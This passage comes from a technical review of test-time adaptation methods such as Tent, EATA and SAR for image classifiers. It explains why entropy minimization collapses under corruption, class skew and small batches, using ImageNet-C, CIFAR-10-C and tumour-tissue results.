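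The last layer divides the embedding space into regions, one for each class. Tent updates only normalization layers, so the boundaries between regions stay fixed while the embeddings move. Corruption displaces the embeddings before Tent starts. Some classes remain inside their own region, but others partly cross into a neighbouring one, so the model predicts the neighbouring class too often. Entropy minimization then pushes the images in that region deeper into it, including the misclassified ones. Because images near the boundary have similar features, the shared update moves many of them in the same direction, and the model is more biased toward the overpredicted class when the next batch arrives.

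A simplified example shows why adaptation can correct a small displacement but enlarges a large one. Suppose a model separates tumours from normal tissue with a single logit a, which is positive for tumour. Four kinds of image are equally common. Corruption lowers every logit by the same amount, and adaptation can only add the same offset to every logit. Each image then pushes the offset by a·p(1−p), as in the earlier two-class calculation.

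| Image | Clean logit | Push | Logit lowered by 1 | Push | Logit lowered by 3 | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical normal | −4 | −0.07 | −5 | −0.03 | −7 | −0.01 |
| Borderline normal | −2 | −0.21 | −3 | −0.14 | −5 | −0.03 |
| Borderline tumour | 2 | +0.21 | 1 | +0.20 | −1 | −0.20 |
| Typical tumour | 4 | +0.07 | 3 | +0.14 | 1 | +0.20 |
| Average | | 0 | | +0.04 | | −0.01 |

After the mild corruption, all four predictions are still right. The tumour images lie closer to the boundary, where predictions push harder, so the offset rises until the logits return to their clean values. After the severe corruption, the model classifies the borderline tumours as normal. They now push downwards and cancel out the upward push from the typical tumours, so the normal images make the overall push downward. Once the offset has fallen by 1, the typical tumours reach the boundary and stop pushing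 upwards, and the average downward push grows to 0.06. The model soon classifies everything as normal.

Tent adjusts thousands of scale and shift parameters, so it can separate classes in ways that the single offset in this example cannot. But the example fits Tent's record of helping under some distribution shifts and collapsing under others with the same loss and update rule.

### Geysers and tumours

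Nielen and colleagues compared predictions before and after entropy minimization in four cases, using a ResNet-50 with group normalization. Two cases come from ImageNet-C, and the other two use images of breast-cancer tissue from hospitals with different scanners and staining procedures. The tissue model was trained on images from hospital 2 and then adapted to images from hospital 4 or 5. The table lists one class from each case.

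| Test images | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, severity 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Fog, severity 5 | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |
| Hospital 4 | Normal tissue | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5 | Normal tissue | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |

Under fog, the source model already predicted "geyser" over 100 times as often as geysers occurred. Nielen and colleagues suggest that fog looks like the steam around a geyser, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. After adaptation, 99.3% of the predictions were "geyser". Even if the other 0.7% were all correct, along with the predictions for every real geyser, accuracy could not exceed 0.9%. Under Gaussian noise, no class accounted for more than 0.3% of the predictions after adaptation.

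The hospital 5 model also performed poorly before adaptation. It labelled 15.0% of the images as tumour when 50.4% contained one, so it could have found at most 30% of the tumours. After entropy minimization, it labelled every image as normal, which is correct about half the time on this balanced test set but misses every tumour.

At hospital 4, the source model also predicted normal tissue too often, but adaptation raised its share of tumour predictions from 37.2% to 47.6%, close to the true 50.2%. So entropy minimization can shrink a prediction bias, as it did in the mild corruption example. No one has established how large a bias must be before it grows instead.

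Four cases are too few to settle that. The hospital comparison is fairer because both cases use the same source model and the same two classes, while the ImageNet-C cases differ in both corruption type and severity. Testing all five severities of fog would show more clearly whether collapse begins when "geyser" reaches a certain share of the predictions.

Nielen and colleagues also changed the loss so that each predicted class contributed equally. The fog run began with the same bias but no longer collapsed. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the change acts directly on the imbalance between classes.

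Nielen and colleagues also tested a rival explanation. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* had blamed collapse on a small number of images with very large gradients, because gradients grow sharply just before a model collapses. Nielen and colleagues ranked images by gradient size in the source model and adapted separately on groups from different parts of the ranking. Results were nearly the same for every group, and models that collapsed on the high-gradient images also collapsed on the low-gradient ones. Nielen and colleagues conclude that large gradients are an effect of collapse. However, their ranking does not track how each image's gradient changes during adaptation, so large gradients might still speed up a collapse that has already begun.

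#### Average accuracy can hide the collapse

The ResNet was tested on 20 pairings of a training hospital with a test hospital. Its balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, averaged 87.4% without adaptation and 87.9% with Tent. But in a substantial fraction of the pairings, accuracy with Tent fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. Gains in other pairings offset these failures in the average, so Tent passes the first test of safety here but fails the second.

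Accuracy averaged over time can mislead in the same way. A model may classify thousands of images well and then collapse near the end of the stream, so its average can look respectable even though the model is no longer usable. For the medical datasets, Nielen and colleagues therefore measured accuracy after adaptation, on a held-out fifth of the images.

They also measured ROC-AUC, which for two classes is the chance that a randomly chosen tumour image gets a higher tumour score than a randomly chosen normal one. It depends only on the order of the scores, not on where the decision boundary lies. No method they tested improved it by more than 1.0 point on average over the four medical datasets. On the hospital data, Tent reduced the ResNet's ROC-AUC from 97.0% to 93.9%. Successful adaptation on these datasets therefore seems mostly to move images to the right side of the boundary while barely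 improving how well the model ranks them.

### The same bias in vision-language models

CLIP classifies an image by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of short texts such as "a photo of a geyser" and choosing the closest. In *Uniformity First*, Adachi, Yamaguchi and Hamagami (2025) measured how often an unadapted CLIP model predicted its most frequently predicted class on ImageNet-C at severity 5. Each class makes up 0.1% of the images, but the most frequently predicted class received 24.45% of predictions under Gaussian noise, 23.96% under impulse noise and 18.89% under shot noise. The share was 0.73% under brightness corruption and 0.84% under JPEG compression.

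Adachi and colleagues attribute this to a loss of information in the embeddings. Corruption makes the embeddings of different images more similar, and many of them fall in the region of a single class. To measure this, they averaged exp(−‖z₁−z₂‖²) over pairs of embeddings z₁ and z₂. The average is 1 if all the embeddings are identical and lower if they are spread out. It was 0.513 on clean ImageNet images, 0.601 with brightness corruption and 0.855 with Gaussian noise.

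Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, connect this compression to what Tent does afterwards. They measured the average cosine similarity between image embeddings, which is 1 when all of them point in the same direction. For CLIP on CIFAR-10 images, it rose from 0.79 without corruption to 0.92 under severe Gaussian noise. Across the 15 corruption types, stronger compression went with a larger loss of accuracy before adaptation, with a correlation of 0.91. Tent then did the most harm where compression was strongest:

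| CIFAR-10-C family | Similarity of embeddings | CLIP without adaptation | CLIP with Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.90–0.92 | 44.68% | 23.96% |
| Digital | mostly 0.86–0.87 | 55.81% | 64.34% |
| Blur | mostly 0.82–0.85 | 63.55% | 65.50% |
| Weather | 0.82–0.85 | 76.48% | 84.81% |
| All 15 types | | 61.16% | 62.03% |

The average over all 15 types rises by nearly a point even though accuracy on noisy images falls by almost half. By contrast, Tent helped the WRN-28-10 network on CIFAR-10-C most on noise. That network first recomputes its batch statistics, which can remove a displacement common to all images before the entropy step acts on it. This version of CLIP uses layer normalization and has no such step. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kang and Guo found that Tent also collapsed on two CLIP models built on ResNets, which use batch normalization.

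Tent collapsed on some corruptions for six of the seven vision-language models tested. In those cases it assigned 61% to 96% of the images to one class, depending on the model, when the true share was 10%. The degree of compression doesn't predict collapse across models. Two of the models that collapsed had similarities of 0.68 and 0.70 on the affected corruptions before adaptation, lower than CLIP's 0.79 on clean images.

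Kang and Guo also prove that entropy minimization strengthens a bias that every image in a batch shares. Suppose the model ranks the same class k first for every image. The entropy of any prediction is at least −ln p_k, where p_k is the largest probability, so p_k ≥ e^(−H). Averaging over the batch, and using the fact that the exponential function is convex, gives

$$\bar p_k \ge e^{-\bar H}$$

With a mean entropy of 0.5, class k must receive at least 61% of the total probability. This minimum rises to 90% at a mean entropy of 0.1 and to 100% at zero.

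The proof assumes that every image has the same top class, which means the model's predictions have already collapsed. This condition doesn't hold before adaptation, since CLIP is 44.68% accurate on noisy CIFAR-10 images. The theorem therefore describes the end of the process. Experiments provide the evidence for the middle, where one class grows from a quarter of the predictions to nearly all of them.

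*Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* offers some support from ordinary classifiers. On ImageNet-C, the embeddings of misclassified images lay far from the last layer's weights for the true class and closer to those for the predicted class, and the gap widened as noise or snow became more severe. Misclassified images lie closer to the wrong class almost by definition, but the widening gap shows that severe corruption displaces them further. The measurement doesn't show whether they move towards the same wrong class, which prediction bias requires.

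### Collapse without an initial bias

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) emphasize the loss itself in *ZeroSiam*. A model that gives every image the same answer with complete certainty has zero entropy, as does one that is certain and always right.

Entropy can also fall without any change in the predicted class. Doubling the logits 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 leaves the same class with the highest logit but lowers entropy from 0.83 to 0.44. Chen and colleagues tracked Tent on ImageNet-C snow at severity 5 and found that the logits grew rapidly and also became more alike across images until one class dominated.

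Press and colleagues played down growing logits as a cause of failure because Tent does not train the last layer. But larger scales in earlier layers can lengthen the embeddings, which can enlarge the logits even when the last layer is fixed. Longer embeddings may also lie further from the clean class averages, so part of the rise in Shift distance may reflect embedding length.

Entropy minimization can cause collapse even without a large initial bias towards one class, when adaptation can change enough of the model. Adachi and colleagues minimized entropy in CLIP by training LoRA adapters, small matrices added to the weights of the network's attention layers. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 23.09% to 0.22%. On the brightness corruption, it fell from 54.89% to 0.70%, although the most frequently predicted class had only 0.73% of the predictions before adaptation.

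Adachi and colleagues also found that restricting the updates helps. Their full method could avoid collapse without one of its stabilizing terms if it updated only the scales and shifts of layer normalization. But this restriction is not enough to prevent collapse. Tent also updates only normalization scales and shifts, and it still collapsed on noise in Kang and Guo's experiment.

### What would tell drift and bias apart

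Press et al. and Nielen et al. agree that entropy minimization tightens whatever groups the embeddings form, including wrong ones, but they disagree about when the failure begins. In the drift account, adaptation first improves the model and then moves the clusters away from the clean classes. In the bias account, corruption has already merged parts of different classes before the first update, and adaptation makes this worse. The time scales also differ. Under fog, one class took over within a few hundred batches, while the drift experiments ran for 50,000 updates.

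Both studies include Gaussian noise at severity 3. In Nielen and colleagues' study, it is the stable ImageNet-C case, where predictions are spread almost evenly over the classes before and after adaptation. Press and colleagues use it to illustrate failure after many updates. The two studies' networks have different normalization layers, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that an even spread of predictions protects a model for one pass but not indefinitely. Bias probably best explains the fast collapses, while drift better describes slow decline from a good start.

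The slow decline may also come from prediction bias that starts very small and grows. Researchers could test this by recording the predicted class shares and the Shift distance throughout a long run on moderate noise. If accuracy falls while the class shares remain even, drift can reduce accuracy without bias. If one class starts to gain share before accuracy falls, bias explains the slow failures too.

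Experiments that change the bias directly would give a firmer answer. One could add an offset favouring one class to a model's last layer, then adapt the model to mildly corrupted images, on which adaptation normally succeeds. If bias causes collapse, a large enough offset should produce it even though the images are unchanged. A second experiment could keep the predicted classes balanced over millions of images. If accuracy still declined, balanced predictions would not be enough to keep adaptation safe. Nielen and colleagues tested their rebalanced loss on single conditions and on a mixture of all 15 corruption types, but even the mixture holds at most 750,000 images, which is probably too few to test for slow drift.

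## Which test conditions make adaptation collapse?

Most of Tent's gains on ImageNet-C come from convenient test conditions, with batches of 64 images, a single corruption and randomly ordered classes. A camera in use may instead send one frame at a time, point at the same few objects for hours, or move between fog and glare. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* tested these three changes separately at severity 5. A ResNet-50 with batch normalization was 18.0% accurate without adaptation, and Tent lowered its accuracy to 2.3% or less in all three tests.

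### How other images in a batch change a prediction

Without adaptation, a model's prediction for an image doesn't depend on the other images in the batch. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* that adaptation removes this independence. The other images help determine the mean and variance that normalize the image's features, which can change its prediction immediately. They also influence how the shared scales and shifts are updated, which affects later batches.

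Suppose a feature responds to wings, averaging 1 for planes and −1 for cars, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. Later layers have learned that a positive value suggests a plane.

| Batch | Mean | Standard deviation | Typical plane (1.0) after normalization | Plane with a weak response (0.5) after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half planes, half cars | 0 | 1.12 | +0.89 | +0.45 |
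| Nine planes to one car | 0.8 | 0.78 | +0.26 | −0.38 |
| Only planes | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |

In the batch of planes, subtracting the mean removes what the planes have in common. About half of them then have negative values, which count as evidence for a car in later layers.

A batch of 64 randomly selected images can avoid this problem because it still gives roughly the right averages, even though it includes at most 6.4% of ImageNet's classes.

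Very small batches fail for a related reason. In an image network, batch normalization averages each feature over positions within an image as well as over images, so it can compute a mean from a single image. Subtracting that mean makes every feature average zero over the image, so the next layer loses information about how strongly the feature is present overall. With single-image batches, Tent's accuracy on the ResNet-50 was 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. Performance dropped sharply once batches had fewer than 8 images. Larger batches make Tent more stable, but Maharana and colleagues call it unrealistic to rely on them at test time.

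Mixed corruptions distort the batch statistics even in large batches. If fog lowers a feature by 2 and noise raises it by 2, the average change in an even mixture is zero, so subtracting the batch mean corrects neither shift. The mixture also increases the variance, and dividing by a larger standard deviation shrinks the differences between classes.

People who submit images to a shared system could exploit this dependence. Wu and colleagues found that a few deliberately crafted images in a batch can cause errors on other users' unaltered images. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that earlier experiments overstated the risk by giving the attacker unrealistic access, and reports that adaptation methods are more robust than previously believed.

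### Skewed classes without any corruption

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, introduced TTAB, a benchmark that separates the effect of skewed classes from the effect of corruption. They used clean CIFAR-10 images and drew the class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. The smaller α is, the more a few classes dominate. The table gives error rates.

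| Method | α = 1 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 6.5% | 5.5% | 7.8% |
| Batch statistics alone | 18.2% | 64.5% | 77.8% |
| Tent, with a reset after each batch | 17.6% | 63.3% | 76.8% |
| Tent, without resets | 16.2% | 62.2% | 76.3% |

Batch statistics cause nearly all the added error here. At the strongest skew they raise the error by 70 points, and the entropy step lowers it by only 1.5. Resetting the weights after each batch does not help, because each new batch distorts the statistics again. These figures are also optimistic for Tent, because Zhao and colleagues used the true labels to choose its learning rate and number of steps.

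The skew itself isn't necessarily harmful. MEMO, the method that uses altered copies of each image, had an error of 0.1% at α = 0.01. Zhao and colleagues' version keeps the stored statistics, combines the gradients from the whole batch and then resets the model. If nearly every image in a batch has the same class, biasing the model towards that class probably corrects the few mistakes, and the reset stops the bias from affecting the next batch.

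Results were also poor when the class order was skewed and the images were corrupted. On CIFAR-10-C, the source model's error was 44.3%, and it rose to 79.9% with batch statistics and 79.6% with Tent. On ImageNet-C, the error rose from 82.4% to 96.3% with batch statistics and 97.5% with Tent, so the entropy step increased the error slightly there.

### Models with other normalization layers

*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* identifies batch normalization as a main cause of instability, and its 2025 extension, *Adapt in the Wild*, repeats the diagnosis. With group or layer normalization, the rest of the batch cannot distort the statistics. The 2023 experiments compared two ResNet-50s and a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-C at severity 5:

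| Model | Source model | Tent, images in class order | Tent, one image per batch | Tent, 15 corruptions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalization | 18.0% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50, group normalization | 30.6% | 22.0% | 21.5% | 13.4% |
| ViT-B/16, layer normalization | 29.9% | 47.3% | 47.7% | 16.5% |

The model with layer normalization gained more than 17 points in two of the settings. The model with group normalization lost accuracy in all three, though it stayed well above chance.

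The group-normalized model also fails under ordinary test conditions, with classes evenly mixed. Zhao and colleagues found that Tent raised the model's error from 70.4% to 76.8%, which leaves an accuracy of 23.2%. The accuracy is close to this when images arrive in class order or one at a time, so the corruption probably causes the failure regardless of how the images are batched. Under similar conditions, Tent reduced the error of a batch-normalized ResNet-50 from 82.4% to 61.9%.

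Replacing batch normalization therefore makes a model less sensitive to the makeup of a batch, but can make it more sensitive to severe corruption. The batch-normalized model's error was 72.3% with batch statistics alone, slightly higher than the other model's 70.4%, so starting accuracy does not explain this. Batch normalization may help because it subtracts any shift that all images in a batch share, including one that earlier updates introduced. In a varied batch, this could counteract a growing bias towards one class.

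The result on mixed corruptions is harder to interpret because the mixed stream was also much longer. It contained 750,000 images and took about 11,700 updates, compared with 782 for a single condition. Mixing cannot distort the normalization statistics of the layer-normalized model, so its fall in accuracy from 29.9% to 16.5% must come from the updates. A corruption that makes the model collapse could have damaged the shared weights for the other fourteen, but the longer run could also have caused the fall.

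Mixing corruptions does less harm when they are moderate. At severity 3, Tent raised accuracy from 39.7% to 41.1% with batch normalization and from 53.8% to 70.2% with layer normalization, but lowered it from 54.0% to 33.1% with group normalization.

These results also limit what we can conclude from the stable CIFAR-10-C runs in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, because its long stream kept each corruption for 32 batches at a time.

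### Gains on one corruption and collapse on another

The averages combine large gains with near-total failures. The table shows accuracy on some of the corruptions when images arrived in class order:

| Corruption | ResNet-50 (group), source | ResNet-50 (group), Tent | ViT-B/16 (layer), source | ViT-B/16 (layer), Tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 17.9% | 2.6% | 9.4% | 32.7% |
| Shot noise | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 1.4% |
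| Defocus blur | 19.7% | 13.9% | 29.1% | 54.4% |
| Snow | 40.4% | 16.5% | 15.8% | 7.7% |
| Fog | 33.6% | 1.8% | 47.4% | 69.3% |
| Pixelation | 28.4% | 49.4% | 44.5% | 69.4% |

Tent improved the ViT's accuracy on 12 of the 15 corruptions, but the ResNet's on only 4. The ViT's average accuracy rose by 17.4 points, but it still fails the second test of safety because it lost accuracy on snow, shot noise and frost, with accuracy on frost dropping from 26.3% to 12.0%.

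Neither the type of corruption nor the source model's accuracy reliably predicts these failures. The ViT's accuracy more than tripled on Gaussian noise but collapsed on shot noise, although the two corruptions look alike and the model had low accuracy on both before adaptation. The ResNet collapsed on fog, but the ViT did not. Before adaptation, the ResNet was less accurate on pixelation than on fog, yet Tent improved its accuracy on pixelation.

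On CIFAR-10-C, source accuracy better predicted whether Tent would raise the error. Zhao and colleagues tested a ResNet-26 with group normalization at severity 5, with evenly mixed classes. Tent raised the error on the five corruptions where the source model's error was above 40%, for example from 56.1% to 86.4% on Gaussian noise. On the other ten, where the source error was at most 30.6%, Tent left the error unchanged or reduced it, for example from 21.6% to 14.7% on defocus blur. This fits the idea that sharpening predictions reinforces mistakes when the model makes too many of them. But a cutoff from this model would not carry over to ImageNet-C, where Tent often improved models with source errors far above 40%.

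### What changes inside the model

*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* recorded the size of the gradients while Tent adapted the group-normalized ResNet-50 to Gaussian noise. At severity 3, the gradients stayed stable and the model kept predicting many classes. At severity 5, they grew sharply, then fell almost to zero as the model began to put every image in one class. They fell because the gradient of entropy is close to zero when predictions are nearly certain.

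SAR, the paper's proposed remedy, skips high-entropy predictions to try to exclude images with large gradients. Nielen and colleagues focus instead on the source model's prediction bias, which the corruption causes and Tent inherits.

*Adapt in the Wild* looked for earlier signs in the features entering the last layer. One of its measures, inequity, starts from the average feature vector of a batch. If the batch contains many classes, this average should not resemble any one of them. Let p′ be the model's prediction for the average vector, H(p′) its entropy and C the number of classes. Inequity is

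$$I = \ln C - H(p')$$

One measure is zero when the prediction is spread evenly over the classes and reaches ln 1000, or 6.91, when an ImageNet model is certain of one class. The other, redundancy, adds up the squared correlations between different features, so it rises when many features carry the same information.

Inequity and redundancy were both higher before adaptation when the corruption was more severe. At severity 5, inequity grew faster and faster from early in the run. Redundancy stayed steady while accuracy was improving, then rose sharply as the model collapsed. At severity 3, both measures remained stable.

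Inequity roughly measures prediction bias, so its early growth supports the view that bias explains fast collapse. However, these runs used shuffled images. In a batch with only one class, the average vector should resemble that class, so high inequity would be normal.

### When some classes never appear

For weeks, a wildlife camera may record only a few of the species its model can classify. Weerasinghe, Tennakoon and colleagues studied such streams in *Logit-Adjusted Test-Time Adaptation under Partial Class Imbalance*. They trained a small network on MNIST and adapted it to noisy digits. Accuracy stayed stable when all ten digits appeared, but when only one appeared, accuracy over all digits first rose and then declined. With a stream of only 5s, the features of other digits moved towards those of the 5s.

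Weerasinghe and colleagues trace this to the shift parameter β. In the simplest case, β feeds directly into the last layer, where each class i has a weight vector w_i and a logit z_i. For one image, an entropy step of size η changes β by

$$\Delta\beta = \eta\sum_i p_i\,(z_i-\bar z)\,w_i$$

Here z̄ is the average of the logits, weighted by the predicted probabilities. The factor p_i(z_i − z̄) equals the push on each logit derived earlier, p_i(ln p_i + H), and is positive for the leading class. If the model predicts class c for almost every image, each step moves β mainly in the direction of w_c. Moving β by s·w_c changes the logit of any class k by s(w_k·w_c) on every image.

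Suppose the weight vectors for the digits 5, 3 and 1 are (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). Moving β by twice the vector for 5 raises the logit for 5 by 2 and the logit for 3 by 1.2, and leaves the logit for 1 unchanged. An image of a 1 whose logits were 1, 1 and 2.5 now has logits of 3, 2.2 and 2.5, so the model classifies it as a 5.

For earlier normalization layers, Weerasinghe and colleagues treat the layers in between as approximately linear. They also assume that the push has constant strength, though it weakens as predictions become certain. The derivation therefore explains the direction of the drift better than its size.

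They then tested a batch-normalized ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at severity 5. The stream had 150,000 images, including repeats, from only 100 of the 1,000 classes, but accuracy was measured on separate images from all the classes. Averaged over the run, Tent scored 23.7%, compared with 18.0% for the source model. It did worse than the source model on five corruptions, including defocus blur (12.4% compared with 17.9%) and brightness (53.8% compared with 58.9%).

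The average also doesn't show how much accuracy changed during the run. On the contrast corruption, the source model scored 5.4%. Tent peaked at about 19% but averaged 4.9% over the run, so its accuracy must have later fallen below the source model's. Across all corruptions, peak accuracy was on average 64.2% higher than the run average in relative terms, equivalent to a model that averages 10% and peaks at 16.4%.

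Tent was also unstable on the layer-normalized ViT. Its accuracy averaged 57.1%, and its peak was on average 95.2% higher than the run average. A peak 95.2% higher than 57.1% would exceed 100%, so the figure must come from corruptions where accuracy rose and then fell to nearly zero.

An operator who measures accuracy only on incoming images could miss this damage, because the model may stay accurate on the classes present while losing the ability to recognize absent ones. The errors would appear only when those classes return.

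### The quality of the source model

Zhao and colleagues also tested how much adaptation depends on the source model. They saved a ResNet-26 at different stages of training and adapted each version to CIFAR-10-C. Versions that were more accurate on corrupted images before adaptation were also more accurate after it, so adaptation did not make up for a weak source model.

Tent cannot correct the last layer directly, so good features are not enough if that layer was fitted to a different class mix from the test data. In another test on CIFAR-10-C, Zhao and colleagues kept a well-trained feature extractor and fitted last layers to skewed data. Tent cut the error from 12.6% to 7.0% when the test images had the same class mix, but raised it from 76.1% to 80.1% when all classes were equally common.

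Zhao and colleagues report that training source models on heavily altered images, using AugMix and PixMix, made them more robust but reduced the benefit of adaptation. Fully trained models that used these techniques were still the most accurate after adaptation, and final accuracy matters more than the size of the gain when choosing a model.

### Tuning without labels

Even under ordinary test conditions, Tent can fail if its settings are wrong. Zhao and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of update steps per batch on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise. The table gives Tent's accuracy:

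| Learning rate | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 67.2% | 69.6% | 71.3% | 72.0% | 72.5% |
| 0.001 | 69.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% | 73.5% | 73.7% |
| 0.005 | 73.3% | 69.8% | 70.8% | 63.5% | 33.7% |
| 0.01 | 66.7% | 62.3% | 38.5% | 38.7% | 30.5% |
| 0.05 | 26.7% | 17.5% | 16.9% | 14.5% | 19.4% |

The best and worst settings differ by 59.2 points. The best number of steps depends on the learning rate. Going from one step to five helps at a learning rate of 0.001, but cuts accuracy by more than half at 0.005.

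Zhao and colleagues then used true labels to choose the best model. For each batch, they ran up to 50 update steps, kept the version that was most accurate on that batch and started the next batch from it. Accuracy improved over the first several batches and then dropped quickly. They show this in detail for SHOT, a method that combines entropy minimization with the model's own predicted labels, and report the same problem for Tent. The version that does best on one batch may fit it too closely, and because the damage appears only on later images, it can't be detected with the current batch's labels.

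A deployed system lacks even those labels. The operator must choose the settings before knowing which corruptions will appear, how long they will last or which classes will be missing. The operator cannot use entropy in place of accuracy to make this choice, because entropy falls both when adaptation succeeds and when it collapses.

Small updates are a sensible precaution. In the table, one step at the lowest learning rate scores only 6.5 points below the best setting. But that experiment covers 10,000 images with a single corruption, and small steps can still add up over a longer stream. Tuning also can't compensate for badly distorted batch statistics. In the most skewed CIFAR-10 streams, Tent's error was still 76.3% even when the true labels were used to choose its settings.

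## Can filtering, rebalancing or resetting prevent collapse?

Because operators have no labels for tuning adaptation, researchers have tried to build protection into the methods. Some methods leave doubtful images out of the update or stop one class from dominating it. Others regularly reset the model to its source weights. A method can also avoid collapse by hardly adapting, so any of these methods is worth using only if it keeps most of Tent's gains.

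### EATA: learning from fewer images

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, built EATA by adding two filters and a penalty to Tent.

The reliability filter skips any image whose prediction has an entropy H above a threshold E₀ = 0.4 ln C, where C is the number of classes. The threshold is 2.76 nats for ImageNet and 0.92 nats for CIFAR-10. The remaining images get a weight of exp(E₀ − H), so confident predictions count for more. On ImageNet, a prediction with an entropy of 0.5 nats has a weight of 9.6, and one with 2.5 nats has a weight of 1.3.

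The filter is based on a small experiment in which Niu and colleagues sorted images with Gaussian noise by entropy and adapted a model on different portions of them. Low-entropy images improved the model more, and including those with the highest entropy made it worse. *The Entropy Enigma* found that Tent can improve a model without any low-entropy images. The two results are compatible because higher-entropy images can help on their own and still be less useful than low-entropy ones.

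The redundancy filter compares each prediction p with a running average m of earlier predictions:

$$\cos(p,m)=\frac{p\cdot m}{\lVert p\rVert\,\lVert m\rVert}$$

To save computation, EATA skips the image if this similarity is above a threshold, since similar predictions produce similar gradients. The filter should also slow collapse onto a single class. Once most predictions are "geyser", the average resembles a geyser prediction, and EATA skips further images that it predicts as "geyser".

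The penalty keeps the adapted scales and shifts θ close to their source values θ⁰:

$$\beta\sum_i \omega_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^0)^2$$

The importance ω_i is large if small changes to weight i strongly affect the source model's loss on ordinary images. EATA estimates it once, before adaptation, using the model's own predictions as labels. The estimate requires a few hundred unlabelled images that resemble the training data.

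On severe Gaussian noise, the reliability filter and its weighting reduced Tent's error from 71.6% to 65.7%, and adding the redundancy filter reduced it to 65.0%. The number of images used for updates fell from 50,000 to 26,694 and then to 19,121. So the reliability filter provides most of the accuracy gain, while the redundancy filter mainly reduces computation. Averaged over the 15 corruptions at severity 5, EATA reached 47.8% accuracy and Tent reached 42.6%.

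The penalty hardly changes these averages, but it preserves accuracy on clean images. Niu and colleagues also ran Tent and EATA through the 15 corruptions without resetting the model between them. Tent's accuracy fell to almost zero after the first three, while EATA's average error was 52.0%, about the same as with resets.

EATA saves less time than expected from the image counts, because the images it keeps go through the network twice. It took 102 seconds to process 50,000 images, compared with 113 seconds for Tent.

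Filtering cannot repair distorted batch statistics. *Adapt in the Wild* reports that when images arrived in class order, a batch-normalized ResNet-50 was 0.9% accurate with EATA and 18.0% without adaptation. With single-image batches, its accuracy with EATA was 0.1%. Niu and colleagues suggest processing each new image together with the previous ones. With a window of 64 images, the filters without the penalty raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 2.2% to 32.4%. But this works only if the recent images are varied enough to give sensible averages.

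### Why EATA did almost nothing on CIFAR-10-C

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* tested its own version of EATA in the 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C. On average, EATA's accuracy differed by only 0.09 points from that of batch statistics alone and by 1.08 points from Tent's. EATA and batch statistics each did worse than the source model in 7 conditions. The paper concludes that reliability filtering can restrict adaptation so much that the entropy step has little effect.

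The experiment's settings suggest a different explanation. It used EATA's values for ImageNet, a redundancy threshold of 0.05 and a penalty strength β of 2,000. For CIFAR-10, Niu and colleagues use a threshold of 0.4 and a β of 1.

A threshold of 0.05 makes almost no sense with ten classes. Suppose the model predicts each class equally often, so every entry of the average m is 0.1. Since the probabilities in p sum to one, p·m is 0.1, and the length of m is 0.316. The similarity is therefore

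$$\cos(p,m)=\frac{0.1}{0.316\,\lVert p\rVert}=\frac{0.316}{\lVert p\rVert}$$

The length of p is at most 1, which it reaches when the model is completely certain. With 10 classes, the similarity therefore can't fall below 0.316, so a threshold of 0.05 rejects every image. With 1,000 classes the minimum is 0.032, so confident predictions can pass.

An uneven average could let through a class that the model has almost stopped predicting, but this should be rare with batches of 200. The first batch can still produce an update because it has no earlier average to compare with, which could account for the small remaining difference from batch statistics.

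Other results fit this explanation. In the long CIFAR-10-C stream, EATA scored exactly 72.46% both times Gaussian noise appeared, the same as batch statistics. But with the intended CIFAR-10 settings, Niu and colleagues' version adapted on an average of 8,153 of the 10,000 images per condition. Its average error was 19.7%, slightly below Tent's 20.2%. The 2026 experiment did not record how many images passed each filter, so the explanation is based on the arithmetic and the settings.

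The 0.09-point result is therefore poor evidence about reliability filters, but it shows how easily a wrong setting can go unnoticed. This version of EATA still beat the source model by 12.25 points on average because the batch statistics kept working. An operator could have spotted the problem at once, without labels, by counting the images entering each update.

### SAR: filtering, flat minima and recovery

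SAR, the method proposed in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, uses EATA's entropy threshold but gives all the remaining images equal weight. It also changes how the model takes a step. SAR first moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises entropy fastest:

$$\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{\nabla \bar H}{\lVert\nabla \bar H\rVert}$$

It computes the gradient at this worse position, returns to the original weights and applies that gradient there. This favours flat regions of the loss, where entropy stays low even if the weights change slightly, so an unusually large step should do less damage.

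As a last resort, SAR resets the model when a running average of entropy falls below a small threshold, since collapsed models make almost perfectly certain predictions.

*Adapt in the Wild* added these parts one at a time to a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-C at severity 5:

| Version | Images in class order | 15 corruptions mixed | One image per batch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 47.3% | 16.5% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
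| With the filter | 53.1% | 55.2% | 50.5% | 52.9% |
| With the filter and flat-minimum step | 54.5% | 57.1% | 55.7% | 55.8% |
| Full SAR, with recovery | 58.0% | 57.1% | 56.3% | 57.1% |

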